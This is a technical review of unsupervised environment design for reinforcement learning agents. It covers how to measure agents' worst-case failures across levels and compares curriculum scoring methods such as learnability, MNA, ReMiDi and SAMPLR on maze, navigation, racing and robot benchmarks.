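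A level counts as solvable if the agent can reach the goal. With several robots, each robot's path is checked separately, so a level may pass even if the robots would block each other in a narrow corridor.

Terrain has no such check, so Gilewicz and colleagues use the trained robots instead. A terrain counts as solvable if any run of any method crosses it at least once in four episodes. With 14 methods and five runs each, every terrain gets 280 attempts. They then measure success on the solvable terrains in a separate set of episodes, because if they reused the same ones, a lucky crossing that qualified a terrain would also inflate its score.

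The filter matters much more for some robots than for others. Judging by how much the filter raises the scores, about 98% of the hardest random terrains counted as solvable for the W01-TEK robot, but only about half did for the Unitree Go2. The filter also removes any failures that all the tested agents share, and adding a stronger method to the comparison would change the set of levels used to test every agent.

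### Why the worst levels need a second run

An agent's lowest-scoring levels include some that are hard for it and some where it was unlucky. Scoring the agent on the same episodes used to pick these levels makes it look weaker on them than it is.

The effect is easiest to see when no level is harder than any other. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.5 on every level and plays four episodes on each. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution:

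| Successes out of 4 | Score | Share of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/16 = 6.25% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4/16 = 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6/16 = 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4/16 = 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 = 6.25% |

The worst quarter consists of the 6.25% of levels with no successes and another 18.75% with one success. Its average score is

(6.25% × 0 + 18.75% × 0.25) / 25% = 0.1875

The agent appears to solve its worst levels only 19% of the time, but it would solve them half the time if it tried them again. Gilewicz and colleagues also got 19% when they simulated 2,000 such levels.

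More episodes reduce the bias, but a smaller α increases it. With 10 episodes per level, the agent would score 0.30 on the worst quarter of levels and only 0.09 on the worst 1%. Running the agent again on the selected levels removes this bias because the new episodes did not affect which levels were selected. At α = 1%, ten more episodes on each of the 100 selected levels add only 1,000 episodes to the original 100,000.

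Gilewicz and colleagues use a variant called cross-fitting. They run every level in two independent passes of four episodes each, rank the levels on the first pass and score the worst quarter on the second. They then swap the two passes and average the results. Every episode is used for both ranking and scoring, but never to score a selection it was used to make. In their simulation, this gave an estimate of 0.49, close to the true value of 0.5.

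Neither approach guarantees that the selected levels are the worst. In another made-up case, the agent's true success rate is 0.25 on a quarter of the levels and 0.75 on the rest, so it should score 0.25 on the worst quarter.

| Episodes used for ranking | True value | Scored on the same episodes | Scored on new episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

With only four episodes per level, the agent does badly on some easy levels by chance, and these are selected instead of harder ones. The new episodes correctly measure success on the selected levels, but those levels are easier than the true worst ones, so the agent looks more robust than it is. Here this error is even larger than the one from reusing the episodes. Even with a second run, the ranking therefore needs enough episodes per level.

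This may have affected the quadruped benchmark. For W01-TEK robots trained by domain randomisation, the cross-fitted success rate on the worst quarter of the easier terrains was 84.6%, compared with 84.5% on all of them. Either these terrains are about equally hard for the robot, or four episodes are too few to find the hard ones. On the hardest terrains, the rate was 16.0% on the worst quarter and 36.0% overall, so the ranking did pick out harder levels there.

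### Comparing two methods level by level

Each agent's CVaR is based on its own worst levels, so two methods can have the same CVaR but fail on different levels. To check whether one method is better everywhere, Rutherford and colleagues run both on the same levels and average each method's success rate on each level over its training runs. They plot the results on a grid, where each cell shows the number of levels that method A solves x% of the time and method B solves y% of the time. Levels on the diagonal are equally hard for both methods. One method dominates if all the other levels lie on one side of the diagonal, but if they lie on both sides, each method solves some levels more often than the other does.

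Chance also moves levels off the diagonal. Even with the 40 episodes per level in the quadruped benchmark, two identical policies that solve every level half the time would tie on only 9% of levels, and each would score higher on about 46%. The number of levels on which one policy scores higher is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that it is the better policy.

To calculate the noise reference for a level, Gilewicz and colleagues take the average of the two observed success rates, p = (A + B)/2, and work out the expected gap between two policies that both succeed with probability p:

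Reference gap = E|X − Y| / 40, with X and Y drawn independently from Binomial(40, p)

They average this over all levels to get a reference value, which they compare with the average observed gap, |A − B|. For the two identical policies above, the reference value is about 9 percentage points. They also report the average difference, A − B, with a 95% interval from resampling the levels.

Both numbers are necessary to detect relocation. Suppose method A succeeds 90% of the time in corridors and 70% of the time in rooms, while B does the reverse, and half the levels are of each kind. Switching from A to B would reduce failures in rooms and increase them in corridors. The average difference would miss this change because it is zero, but the average gap is about 20 points, compared with about 7 from luck alone.

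The reference accounts for chance in the test episodes but not in training. Some training runs turn out better than others, so even two groups of five agents trained by the same method could differ by more than the reference. A large gap shows that these particular agents fail on different levels. Attributing the gap to the methods would also require comparing each method's agents with agents from further runs of the same method.

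### What random levels cannot show

Even a perfect result leaves room for failures. Suppose an agent always fails on a share q of levels and always solves the others. The chance that 10,000 random levels include none of its failures is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The largest q for which this chance is still 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3.0 / 10,000 = 0.03%

A test with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. There are more than 10⁴⁷ possible mazes with 50 blocks, and 0.03% of them is over 10⁴³. Running each level ten times doesn't tighten the 0.03% bound.

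The bound also depends on how the test draws its levels. A random generator that seldom produces mazes requiring a key will rarely test whether the agent can use one, even if such mazes are common where the agent will work. The choice of levels can also change how methods compare. When Rutherford and colleagues lowered the maximum number of walls in their test mazes from 60 to 30, the methods performed about the same. They also warn that random generation may hardly ever produce a valid level when the space of possible levels is very large.

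Sampling more levels from the space cannot reveal failures on levels outside it. Held-out levels extend the test a little. For example, Gilewicz and colleagues use seven families of regular terrain, such as staircases and trenches. For three of their five robots, the method that did best on this terrain was not the one that did best on random terrain.

### Searching for failures of a finished agent

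When failures are rare, random testing can take more episodes than training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once every 110,000 episodes. By the calculation above, a tester would need to run about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

They sped up the search for failures with a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on failures from earlier in the agent's training. They also gave the network the stage of training as an input, because the agent became more reliable as it trained. To search, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the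 agent failed.

The table shows the expected number of episodes until the first failure, for the median of five agents. The driving agent failed if it hit a wall.

| Test | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Search guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had led to failures in training, most recent first. This took about 10,000 episodes. The predictor did much better because it could generalise from old failures to new starting conditions.

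A guided search finds failures quickly but exaggerates how common they are. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by importance weighting, which counts each failure less if the search was more likely than normal to choose its starting conditions:

Estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the normal probability of the starting conditions divided by their probability in the search. Suppose a predictor marks 1% of levels as risky, and a tester draws half of 1,000 test levels from that group. Each risky level gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the agent fails on 100 of the 500 risky levels and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%. A random test of the same size would have found about two failures.

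The estimate is right on average as long as the search can reach every possible failure. It may still be too low in a single test, because 500 ordinary levels without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% on such levels. The search can safely skip most levels only if the predictor correctly identifies which ones are likely to cause failures, and Uesato and colleagues assume that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If training has changed where the agent fails, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong levels.

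A search may also work well against one agent and badly against another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studied attackers that learn to slightly distort a simulated robot's observations. It tested 432 settings of one attack on agents trained by six methods. The strongest 5% of settings against one agent had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another, so an agent can seem robust because the tester chose the wrong settings. The full test used 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work, and took about 8,300 processor-hours for each simulated robot.

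Averages were also misleading here. In one task, the agent with the highest return without an attack, 5,666, fell to −89 against its strongest attacker, the lowest result of the six methods. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum over all attackers and the CVaR over the strongest ones. Their attackers changed observations rather than levels, but a search for bad levels also has settings that would need similar tuning for each agent. The search would also need to check that the levels can be solved.

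Sampling is better for comparing agents, because every agent faces the same levels and the result is a rate, while search is better for finding rare failures. But a search that finds none doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate, because its levels are not a random sample.

### Reporting several training runs

A training method can produce a good agent in one run and a bad one in the next, so a comparison of methods needs several runs, usually called seeds after the random number that starts each one. Rutherford and colleagues use five or ten per method, calculate the CVaR for each run, and then average the results. Averaging the success rates on each level first can make a method look more robust than any of its agents. For example, if two agents each always fail on a different 1% of levels and always succeed on the rest, each has a CVaR of 0 at α = 1%, but their average success rate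 on each of the levels where one fails is 0.5.

The spread between runs also needs a label, because "±" can mean either the standard error or the standard deviation. Rutherford and colleagues report the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average, while Gilewicz and colleagues report the standard deviation, which describes how much individual runs differ. With ten runs, the standard deviation is about three times the standard error.

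Neither figure shows whether a run failed completely. If four runs have a CVaR of 0.8 and a fifth has 0, the average is 0.64 with a standard error of 0.16. The interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of scores, would be 0.8 and hide the failed run. In the quadruped benchmark, for example, some of the Go2 robots never learned to walk.

A large spread between runs can even improve a method's ranking. Gilewicz and colleagues place a method in the top group for a robot if its average is not significantly below the best. On the easier terrains for W01-TEK, a version of PAIRED with 70.3 ± 26.4% made the top group, while training on random easy levels, with 90.2 ± 0.7%, did not. PAIRED's five runs varied too much for its shortfall to be statistically significant. With so few runs, the simplest remedy is to report each run's average success and CVaR next to the summary, and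 to use the number of runs, not episodes or levels, as the sample size when testing whether one training method is better than another.

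## Do the usual scores find the levels an agent still fails?

The CVaR protocol is used to find an agent's worst levels after training, but a teacher has to find them during training. PLR and ACCEL do this by ranking levels with positive value loss (PVL) or maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), which are proxies for regret. Rutherford and colleagues found that these scores mostly don't identify the levels that the student still needs to learn.

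### What PVL and MaxMC pick out

The check used JaxNav, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal across an 11-by-11-metre map with walls on up to 60% of its cells. The robot senses its speed, the direction of the goal, and the distance to obstacles within 6 metres.

Rutherford and colleagues took the best agent they had trained with PLR and MaxMC and ran it on random levels. From these they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on the collected levels again and compared each level's average PVL and MaxMC with the agent's success rate p and with learnability, p(1 − p). Learnability is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time.

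MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with learnability. On solvable levels, regret falls as success rises, so MaxMC tended to be slightly lower where regret was higher. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as half-solved ones.

The level buffers had the same problem. The table gives averages over training for three runs per method. Rutherford and colleagues proposed SFL, shown in the last row, as an alternative.

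| Source of levels | Average success | Median success | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| SFL | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

The older scores seem to have kept out impossible levels, which are probably why average success was lower on random levels. But the scores filled the buffers with levels the student had already mastered. Even the 50 highest-scoring levels in a buffer had low learnability.

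Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value estimates. Two levels can look the same from the robot's starting point even though one is much harder. If the value function predicts a similar return for both, it underestimates the return on the easier one, which raises both of that level's scores. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but PLR and ACCEL improved when they ranked levels by learnability, and SFL got worse when it used PVL, so the choice of score does matter.

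### Sampling for Learnability

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) measures success directly instead of inferring it from a value function. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw thousands of random levels (5,000 in JaxNav, 25,000 in mazes) and run the current student on each for 2,000 steps without training it.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the levels with the highest values, 100 in JaxNav and 1,000 in mazes.
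3. Train the student for 50 to 100 updates on levels drawn evenly from this set, then discard the set and start again. In mazes, half of the training levels are fresh random ones.

The formula multiplies the chance of a success to learn from, p, by the room for improvement, 1 − p. A made-up model gives another reason for using it. If a single number x controls the student's success rate through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the slope of p is p(1 − p), so a small increase in x raises p most at p = 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Tzannetos and colleagues proved in 2023, for two simple learning settings, that training on the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

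SFL had the best results on the worst random levels in both JaxNav and mazes. It beat each older method on more JaxNav levels than it lost on, though not on all of them. In mazes with at most 30 walls, the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL did slightly better than SFL on the very worst levels.

SFL beat both domain randomisation and the older UED methods with four robots in JaxNav, where the older methods had failed to beat domain randomisation. It also beat PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid, a set of three million grid-world tasks with different rules and goals. The tasks SFL chose in XLand-Minigrid had fewer rules than average.

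The extra runs add little training time because the simulators can play thousands of levels at once. Training in single-robot JaxNav took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with robust PLR. On a slow simulator, the extra runs could add much more time.

### Testing regret itself

Rutherford and colleagues also built an oracle, a method with information that a teacher normally lacks. It works like SFL but draws only solvable levels and scores them by 1 − p, which is close to their true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, the oracle was the only method to match SFL on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed ones.

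The failure of PVL and MaxMC is therefore weak evidence against regret as a goal. Regret worked well once the teacher could measure it and identify solvable levels. Where a path-finding algorithm can check solvability, as in JaxNav, a designer could use the oracle's score in ordinary training. But the comparison covers only one task, because regret is hard to measure with several robots.

Other scoring rules show how much depends on the exact formula:

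- Giving the same score to every level that the student solves sometimes but not always still beat the older UED methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, by a smaller margin than SFL. Much of SFL's benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels with a success rate of exactly 0 or 1.
- Using 1 − p, but with a score of zero for levels never solved, matched SFL in JaxNav and did worse in XLand-Minigrid.
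- Moving the highest score from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 gave poor results in JaxNav.

### Rare failures and levels never solved

Learnability measures how fast a student is likely to improve, not how badly it fails. The table compares learnability with regret on solvable levels.

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
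| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A level that the student almost always fails gets the same score as one it almost always solves. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* objects in particular to giving a score of zero to feasible settings that the student has not yet solved. An earlier method, FARR, avoids this problem by training a separate agent on each level to find the best return, but the extra training limits how many levels it can score.

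Levels that the student rarely fails score low for a different reason. SFL ranks levels, so one with p = 0.999 could still enter the set once no level has a success rate nearer to 0.5. But the teacher estimates p from only a few attempts. In ten attempts, the student would fail that level at least once only 1% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰). Otherwise the estimate is p = 1 and the score is zero. SFL will therefore seldom train on the level, even though one failure in a thousand may matter a great deal for a robot that makes thousands of trips. The poor results with a peak at p = 0.99 suggest that concentrating on such levels throughout training doesn't work well either.

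SFL's good results on the worst levels must therefore come partly from transfer. As the student masters levels it solves about half the time, it also starts to solve some that it used to fail every time, which raises those levels' scores above zero. This works only if there are levels of intermediate difficulty between the two groups.

Learnability can also be high when there is nothing to learn. If a coin toss decides whether the student succeeds, p stays at 0.5 and the level keeps the highest possible score, although its regret is zero. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. For other tasks, they suggest using the variance of the return, but luck would inflate that score too.

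Later methods still use learnability, including the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). *PACE* instead makes a trial update to the policy on each candidate level, scores the level by the resulting change in the policy's parameters, and then discards the update. If the only reward is for success, a level that the student never solves would probably change the policy very little, so PACE may give it a low score too.

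### Maximised Negative Advantage

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead and colleagues propose Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), a score that uses the whole episode. It is designed to identify episodes in which the student reached a good position and then wasted it.

Suppose the environment is deterministic and V(s) is the true expected return of the student's policy from state s. Another policy could copy the student's first t actions and then follow the student's policy from there. The best policy must do at least as well as the best of these combinations, so

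Regret ≥ max over t of [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀)

In a made-up maze without discounting, the student starts with an expected return of 0.5 and reaches a junction where the expected return is 0.8. It then takes a wrong turn and gets a return of zero. The best policy could reach the same junction, so its return is at least 0.8 and the student's regret is at least 0.3. PVL would score this episode zero, because the student never did better than predicted.

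MNA turns this bound into a practical score. It subtracts the actual return over the next n steps plus the predicted return after them, instead of V(s₀). It combines the results for different values of n and averages them over the episode.

The bound holds only if the predictions are correct. If the student wrongly predicts that it will reach a walled-off goal, the error would give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero if the student has never solved the level. Like learnability, MNA thus misses solvable levels that the student never solves (p = 0), but it can pick out levels that the student rarely solves. A level that the student solves once in 50 attempts has a learnability of only 0.02, while its MNA can be high.

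### Building the level while the student explores

Mead and colleagues also changed how a teacher builds levels. A teacher like PAIRED's gets only one reward for a finished maze, which makes it hard to learn which object made the maze difficult. Dynamic Environment Generation for UED (DEGen) starts with an empty level and fills in cells only when they come into the student's view. After each addition, the teacher receives the part of the regret score that comes from the student's next steps, so its rewards are frequent and don't depend on cells the student never sees.

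The table shows average success on hand-designed levels, with eight runs per method. Every test level in the second column requires a key. In Sokoban, the agent has to push boxes into storage places.

| Method | Mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
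| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

The key mazes are the clearest test of the scores, because a good score has to find the few random mazes that require the key. PLR with PVL succeeded only 3% of the time, far worse than training without any selection. Changing only the score to MNA raised success to 84%. SFL beat domain randomisation but did worse than PLR with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that SFL's learnability score may have too little information in such mazes, because it uses only the final outcome of an episode.

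DEGen needs both the MNA score and a teacher that builds the level during the episode. With PVL or MaxMC instead of MNA, it did no better than domain randomisation. With MNA but a teacher that built the whole level in advance, the agent succeeded only 34% of the time in ordinary mazes and 8% in key mazes.

In Sokoban, by contrast, switching ACCEL from MaxMC to MNA lowered success from 51% to 21%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when a large share of the remaining levels are hard. SFL probably did badly because the student solved almost none of the random levels, so few levels scored above zero. Four of the 20 test puzzles were never solved under any method.

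DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training levels. In key mazes of 21 by 21 cells, it led to 80% success, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, all using MNA. With 17 by 17 cells, DEGen and PLR had almost the same average success, 78% and 77%, but their students failed in different mazes. In one maze, DEGen's students succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 69% for PLR's.

A DEGen run took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. DEGen also requires knowing which level settings affect what the student sees next, which is easy in a grid but harder in a 3D game or on a real robot. All these tests used hand-designed levels, so they don't show whether MNA reduces failures on the worst random ones.

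### Prediction errors and transfer between levels

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep PVL and add two terms to it. Their method trains a second network to predict what the student will observe next. Its average error is the average transition-prediction loss (ATPL):

Difficulty = PVL + α · ATPL

Cho and colleagues argue that regret also depends on how well the student can predict the results of its actions, which PVL leaves out. But a large prediction error shows that a level is unfamiliar, not necessarily that the student fails it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that random events would also make the error noisy.

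The second term, co-learnability, rewards levels that seem to help the agent with other levels. After the agent trains on a level, TRACED measures how much the difficulty of the levels in the next round has fallen. The formula gives the same credit to every level from the same round, so a useless level can get as much credit as a useful one.

Cho and colleagues added both terms to ACCEL and called the result TRACED. After 10,000 updates, average success in 12 test mazes over ten runs was 66% for TRACED and 54% for ACCEL. Robust PLR reached 65% with twice as many updates. TRACED did much better than ACCEL in labyrinths, but in one maze of sixteen rooms its success rate was 53%, compared with 76% for ACCEL. On the two-legged walker, TRACED's average return was 90 and ACCEL's was 50.

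It is unclear whether the prediction error or co-learnability helps more. In one set of maze runs, success fell from 70% to 40% without the prediction error and to 65% without co-learnability. In another set, which should have tested the same two changes, it fell to 60% and 50%, respectively. Differences between training runs may be larger than the effect of either term.

Cho and colleagues also compared TRACED with SFL in JaxNav with four robots, using the CVaR protocol and three runs. On the worst levels, TRACED beat robust PLR and did about as well as SFL, without measuring success rates as SFL's learnability score does.

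### Choosing levels for novelty

A teacher can also look for levels that give the student new experiences, whether or not the student fails them. Diversity Induced Prioritized Level Replay (DIPLR) compares the states and actions from a new level with those from each stored level, which requires many comparisons. The new level's score is its distance from the most similar stored level.

Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid these comparisons with a method called CENIE. It fits a statistical model to the student's recent states and actions, then measures how unlikely those from a new level are under that model:

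Novelty = −(1/n) Σ log p(state, action)

CENIE then mixes novelty with regret when choosing which levels to replay. The table shows results from five runs on the 20 Formula One circuits.

| Method | Average return | Lowest circuit average |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 392 | −23 |
| PLR with novelty only | 465 | 281 |
| DIPLR | 499 | 93 |
| PLR with CENIE | 553 | 278 |

CENIE raised the return on 19 circuits and lowered it on one, so it seems to have reduced failures, but the gain might be much smaller over a stronger version of the baseline. In Jiang and colleagues' original experiments, robust PLR reached an average return of 534 on the same circuits after slightly less training.

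CENIE also improved PLR and ACCEL in most test mazes and on most walker terrains. On the walker, ACCEL replayed mainly easy and moderate terrain, while ACCEL with CENIE gradually added harder terrain. Teoh and colleagues also estimated the share of possible states and actions that each method covered. CENIE raised that share from 43% to 55% for PLR and from 43% to 48% for ACCEL. Yet ACCEL's students walked better than PLR's, so wider coverage does not by itself mean fewer failures.

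In CarRacing, the estimated regret in PLR's buffer was the same or slightly higher with CENIE, even though CENIE gave less weight to regret. Teoh and colleagues note that value predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar states, which can raise PVL. PVL may therefore partly measure unfamiliarity rather than regret.

Unlike learnability and MNA, novelty can give a high score to a solvable level that the student has never solved. It can also give a high score to an impossible level, so it still needs to be paired with regret or a solvability check. It is little help with rare failures in familiar surroundings, because the student's states and actions there look like those it has already seen.

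## When does minimising the largest regret leave fixable failures in place?

Even a teacher that measures regret exactly can keep choosing levels where no policy could do better, because the student cannot see the information it needs. The student then gets no practice on other levels it could learn to solve.

### Two mazes that look the same

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pair of T-mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, but the student can't see it, so the two levels look identical. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. The level space also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

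The best return on either T-maze is 1. If the student turns left with probability x, its regret is

Goal on the left: 1 − (2x − 1) = 2(1 − x)

Goal on the right: 1 − (1 − 2x) = 2x

At least one of these two regrets is always 1.0 or more, so the student can do no better than turn at random, which gives a regret of 1.0 on both. Irreducible regret is the regret that remains under the best available policy.

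Regret on an ordinary maze cannot exceed 0.9, so at equilibrium the teacher picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. A student that turns at random in T-mazes satisfies minimax regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or none. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. PAIRED's guarantee does not rule it out, because it assumes that a single policy can succeed on every solvable level.

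Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how much irreducible regret weakens the guarantee. Suppose a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value. On any mix of test levels, its average return then falls short of the best single policy's by at most

ε + (lowest achievable largest regret − irreducible regret on the test levels)

With T-mazes in the level space, no policy can get its largest regret below 1.0. If one policy could get the full 0.9 on all the ordinary test mazes, the irreducible regret there would be zero, and the bound would allow a shortfall of 1.0. A student that solves none of these mazes falls short by 0.9, which is within the bound.

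Beukman and colleagues reproduced the problem with a generator that made half of all levels T-mazes. They gave robust PLR the exact regret, calculated from the shortest path, and it soon trained the student almost entirely on T-mazes. The student did poorly on the standard test mazes. In another version, half of the levels blanked out the student's observations. Robust PLR then trained almost entirely on blind levels, though its students still learned to solve many of the test mazes.

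Learnability can have the same problem, because a student that turns at random solves each T-maze half the time.

### Freezing what the student has settled

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which also requires low regret on the levels that the teacher would otherwise ignore. Their algorithm for it, Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi), works in rounds:

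1. Solve the minimax regret game over all levels.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour on every trajectory, or history of observations and actions, that it can produce on the levels the teacher chose.
3. Remove those levels and solve the game again on the rest, changing the policy only on trajectories that are not frozen.
4. Repeat until the teacher has chosen every level in some round.

In the example, the student learns to turn randomly in T-mazes in the first round. Ordinary mazes look different, so it can learn them in the next round. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret unchanged on the levels already removed and cannot raise the largest regret on the others, so the final policy still satisfies ordinary minimax regret.

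Applying minimax regret afresh after every observation can undo the original guarantee. Suppose a level is of type A or B, and the agent sees a signal that is right 99% of the time before betting $100 on the type. Following the signal wins $98 on average on either type, while a correct bet wins $100, so the regret is $2. After the signal appears, both types are still possible. Minimax regret applied at that point ignores how likely each type is, so the agent would bet at random, for a regret of $100.

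Freezing can hurt the student's performance on a remaining level that begins just like a removed one, because the student must keep its old behaviour at the start even if another choice would suit the remaining level better.

The practical version approximates these rounds with a series of level buffers, four in the mazes and two in the other tests. It trains on each buffer for a fixed time instead of waiting for an equilibrium. To check for overlap, it replays the student's actions on the stored levels and compares the observations. It rejects a new level if the whole trajectory matches an old one. If only part of the trajectory matches, it trains only on the part that differs. All rounds share one neural network, so training on new trajectories could still alter behaviour on the old ones.

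### Levers and robots

A game with 64 levers shows the difference between fixable and irreducible regret. One lever is correct, and the student either sees which one or has to guess. When the answer is visible, a correct pull earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so regret is at most 2. When it is hidden, a correct pull earns 10 and a wrong one −10. A random guess then earns −9.7 on average, which leaves an irreducible regret of 19.7.

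Robust PLR trained its students almost entirely on levels that hid which lever was correct. On those levels, its students and ReMiDi's both found the correct lever about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students always pulled the correct lever, while robust PLR's students still chose more or less at random, even though both sets of students had satisfied minimax regret.

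Beukman and colleagues also tested four robots in Brax, a physics simulator. In some levels, the robot had to walk while the level distorted its actions. In others, it had to guess the direction of one action, for a reward of 10,000 if it was right and −10,000 if it was wrong. The table shows average returns over ten runs for walking without distortion.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Lowest-return teacher | ReMiDi |
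|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these tests to have high irreducible regret. They did not compare ReMiDi with domain randomisation, which would have given the student plenty of ordinary levels in the maze and lever tests. The results therefore show that stagnation can happen, but not that ReMiDi is better than domain randomisation.

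They also acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, because a single policy can often do well on every level and inaccurate regret estimates can stop the teacher from focusing on levels where regret can't be reduced. They expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve. Some existing estimates may already be accurate enough to cause it. For example, once the student has guessed right on a T-maze, MaxMC would give that maze a score of 1.0, equal to its true regret.

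### When the curriculum changes the odds

A student that cannot observe everything relevant has to rely on how often each condition occurs in training, and a curriculum changes those frequencies. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads with invisible ice. If the teacher often picks icy roads, the car may learn to drive slowly even in good weather. Changing the frequencies does no harm if the car can observe the ice and training still covers every kind of road.

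In their fruit game, the student must eat an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. In reality, the apple is correct 70% of the time.

| How often the apple is correct | Always apple | Always banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (reality) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 77% (10/13) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.0 |

If a curriculum raises the apple's share to 90%, the student learns to choose the apple, which earns 2.1 in reality instead of the banana's 3.0. Even an exact solution to the minimax regret game earns only 2.8 in reality. It chooses the apple 3 times in 13 because this gives a regret of 2.3 whichever fruit is correct, while always choosing the banana risks a regret of 3.

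In the experiment, the student first had to get through up to eight rooms by kicking open locked doors. Robust PLR kept changing how often the apple was correct, which made it hard for its students to settle on either fruit, and they had the lowest returns. Such changes can also disrupt the network. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that when the policy and value function share layers, the changes keep altering the features the network has to learn.

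A simple fix, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, draws the correct fruit at its real frequency and lets the curriculum choose only the rooms. Students that reached the last room then learned to choose the banana, and they solved levels with more rooms. Domain randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1.0.

### Practising on ice without expecting it

Naive grounding is less useful when practice with rare conditions would help. If ice appears only at its real frequency, the driver seldom learns to handle it. Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects the outcomes that the student learns from. At each step, it does the following:

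1. It calculates the chance of ice on the tiles ahead from the real distribution and the tiles the car has already passed.
2. It copies the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator and redraws the ice ahead using that chance.
3. It runs the student's action in the second simulator and trains the student on the result.

Before the car has passed any tiles, the chance that the next tile is icy is 1 in 16. If 10 of the first 20 tiles were icy, it rises to (1 + 10)/(16 + 20), or about 31%. So the student often meets unusual situations, but learns to expect only as much ice as the tiles it has seen on that track justify.

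The table gives average returns on Formula One circuits over ten runs.

| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

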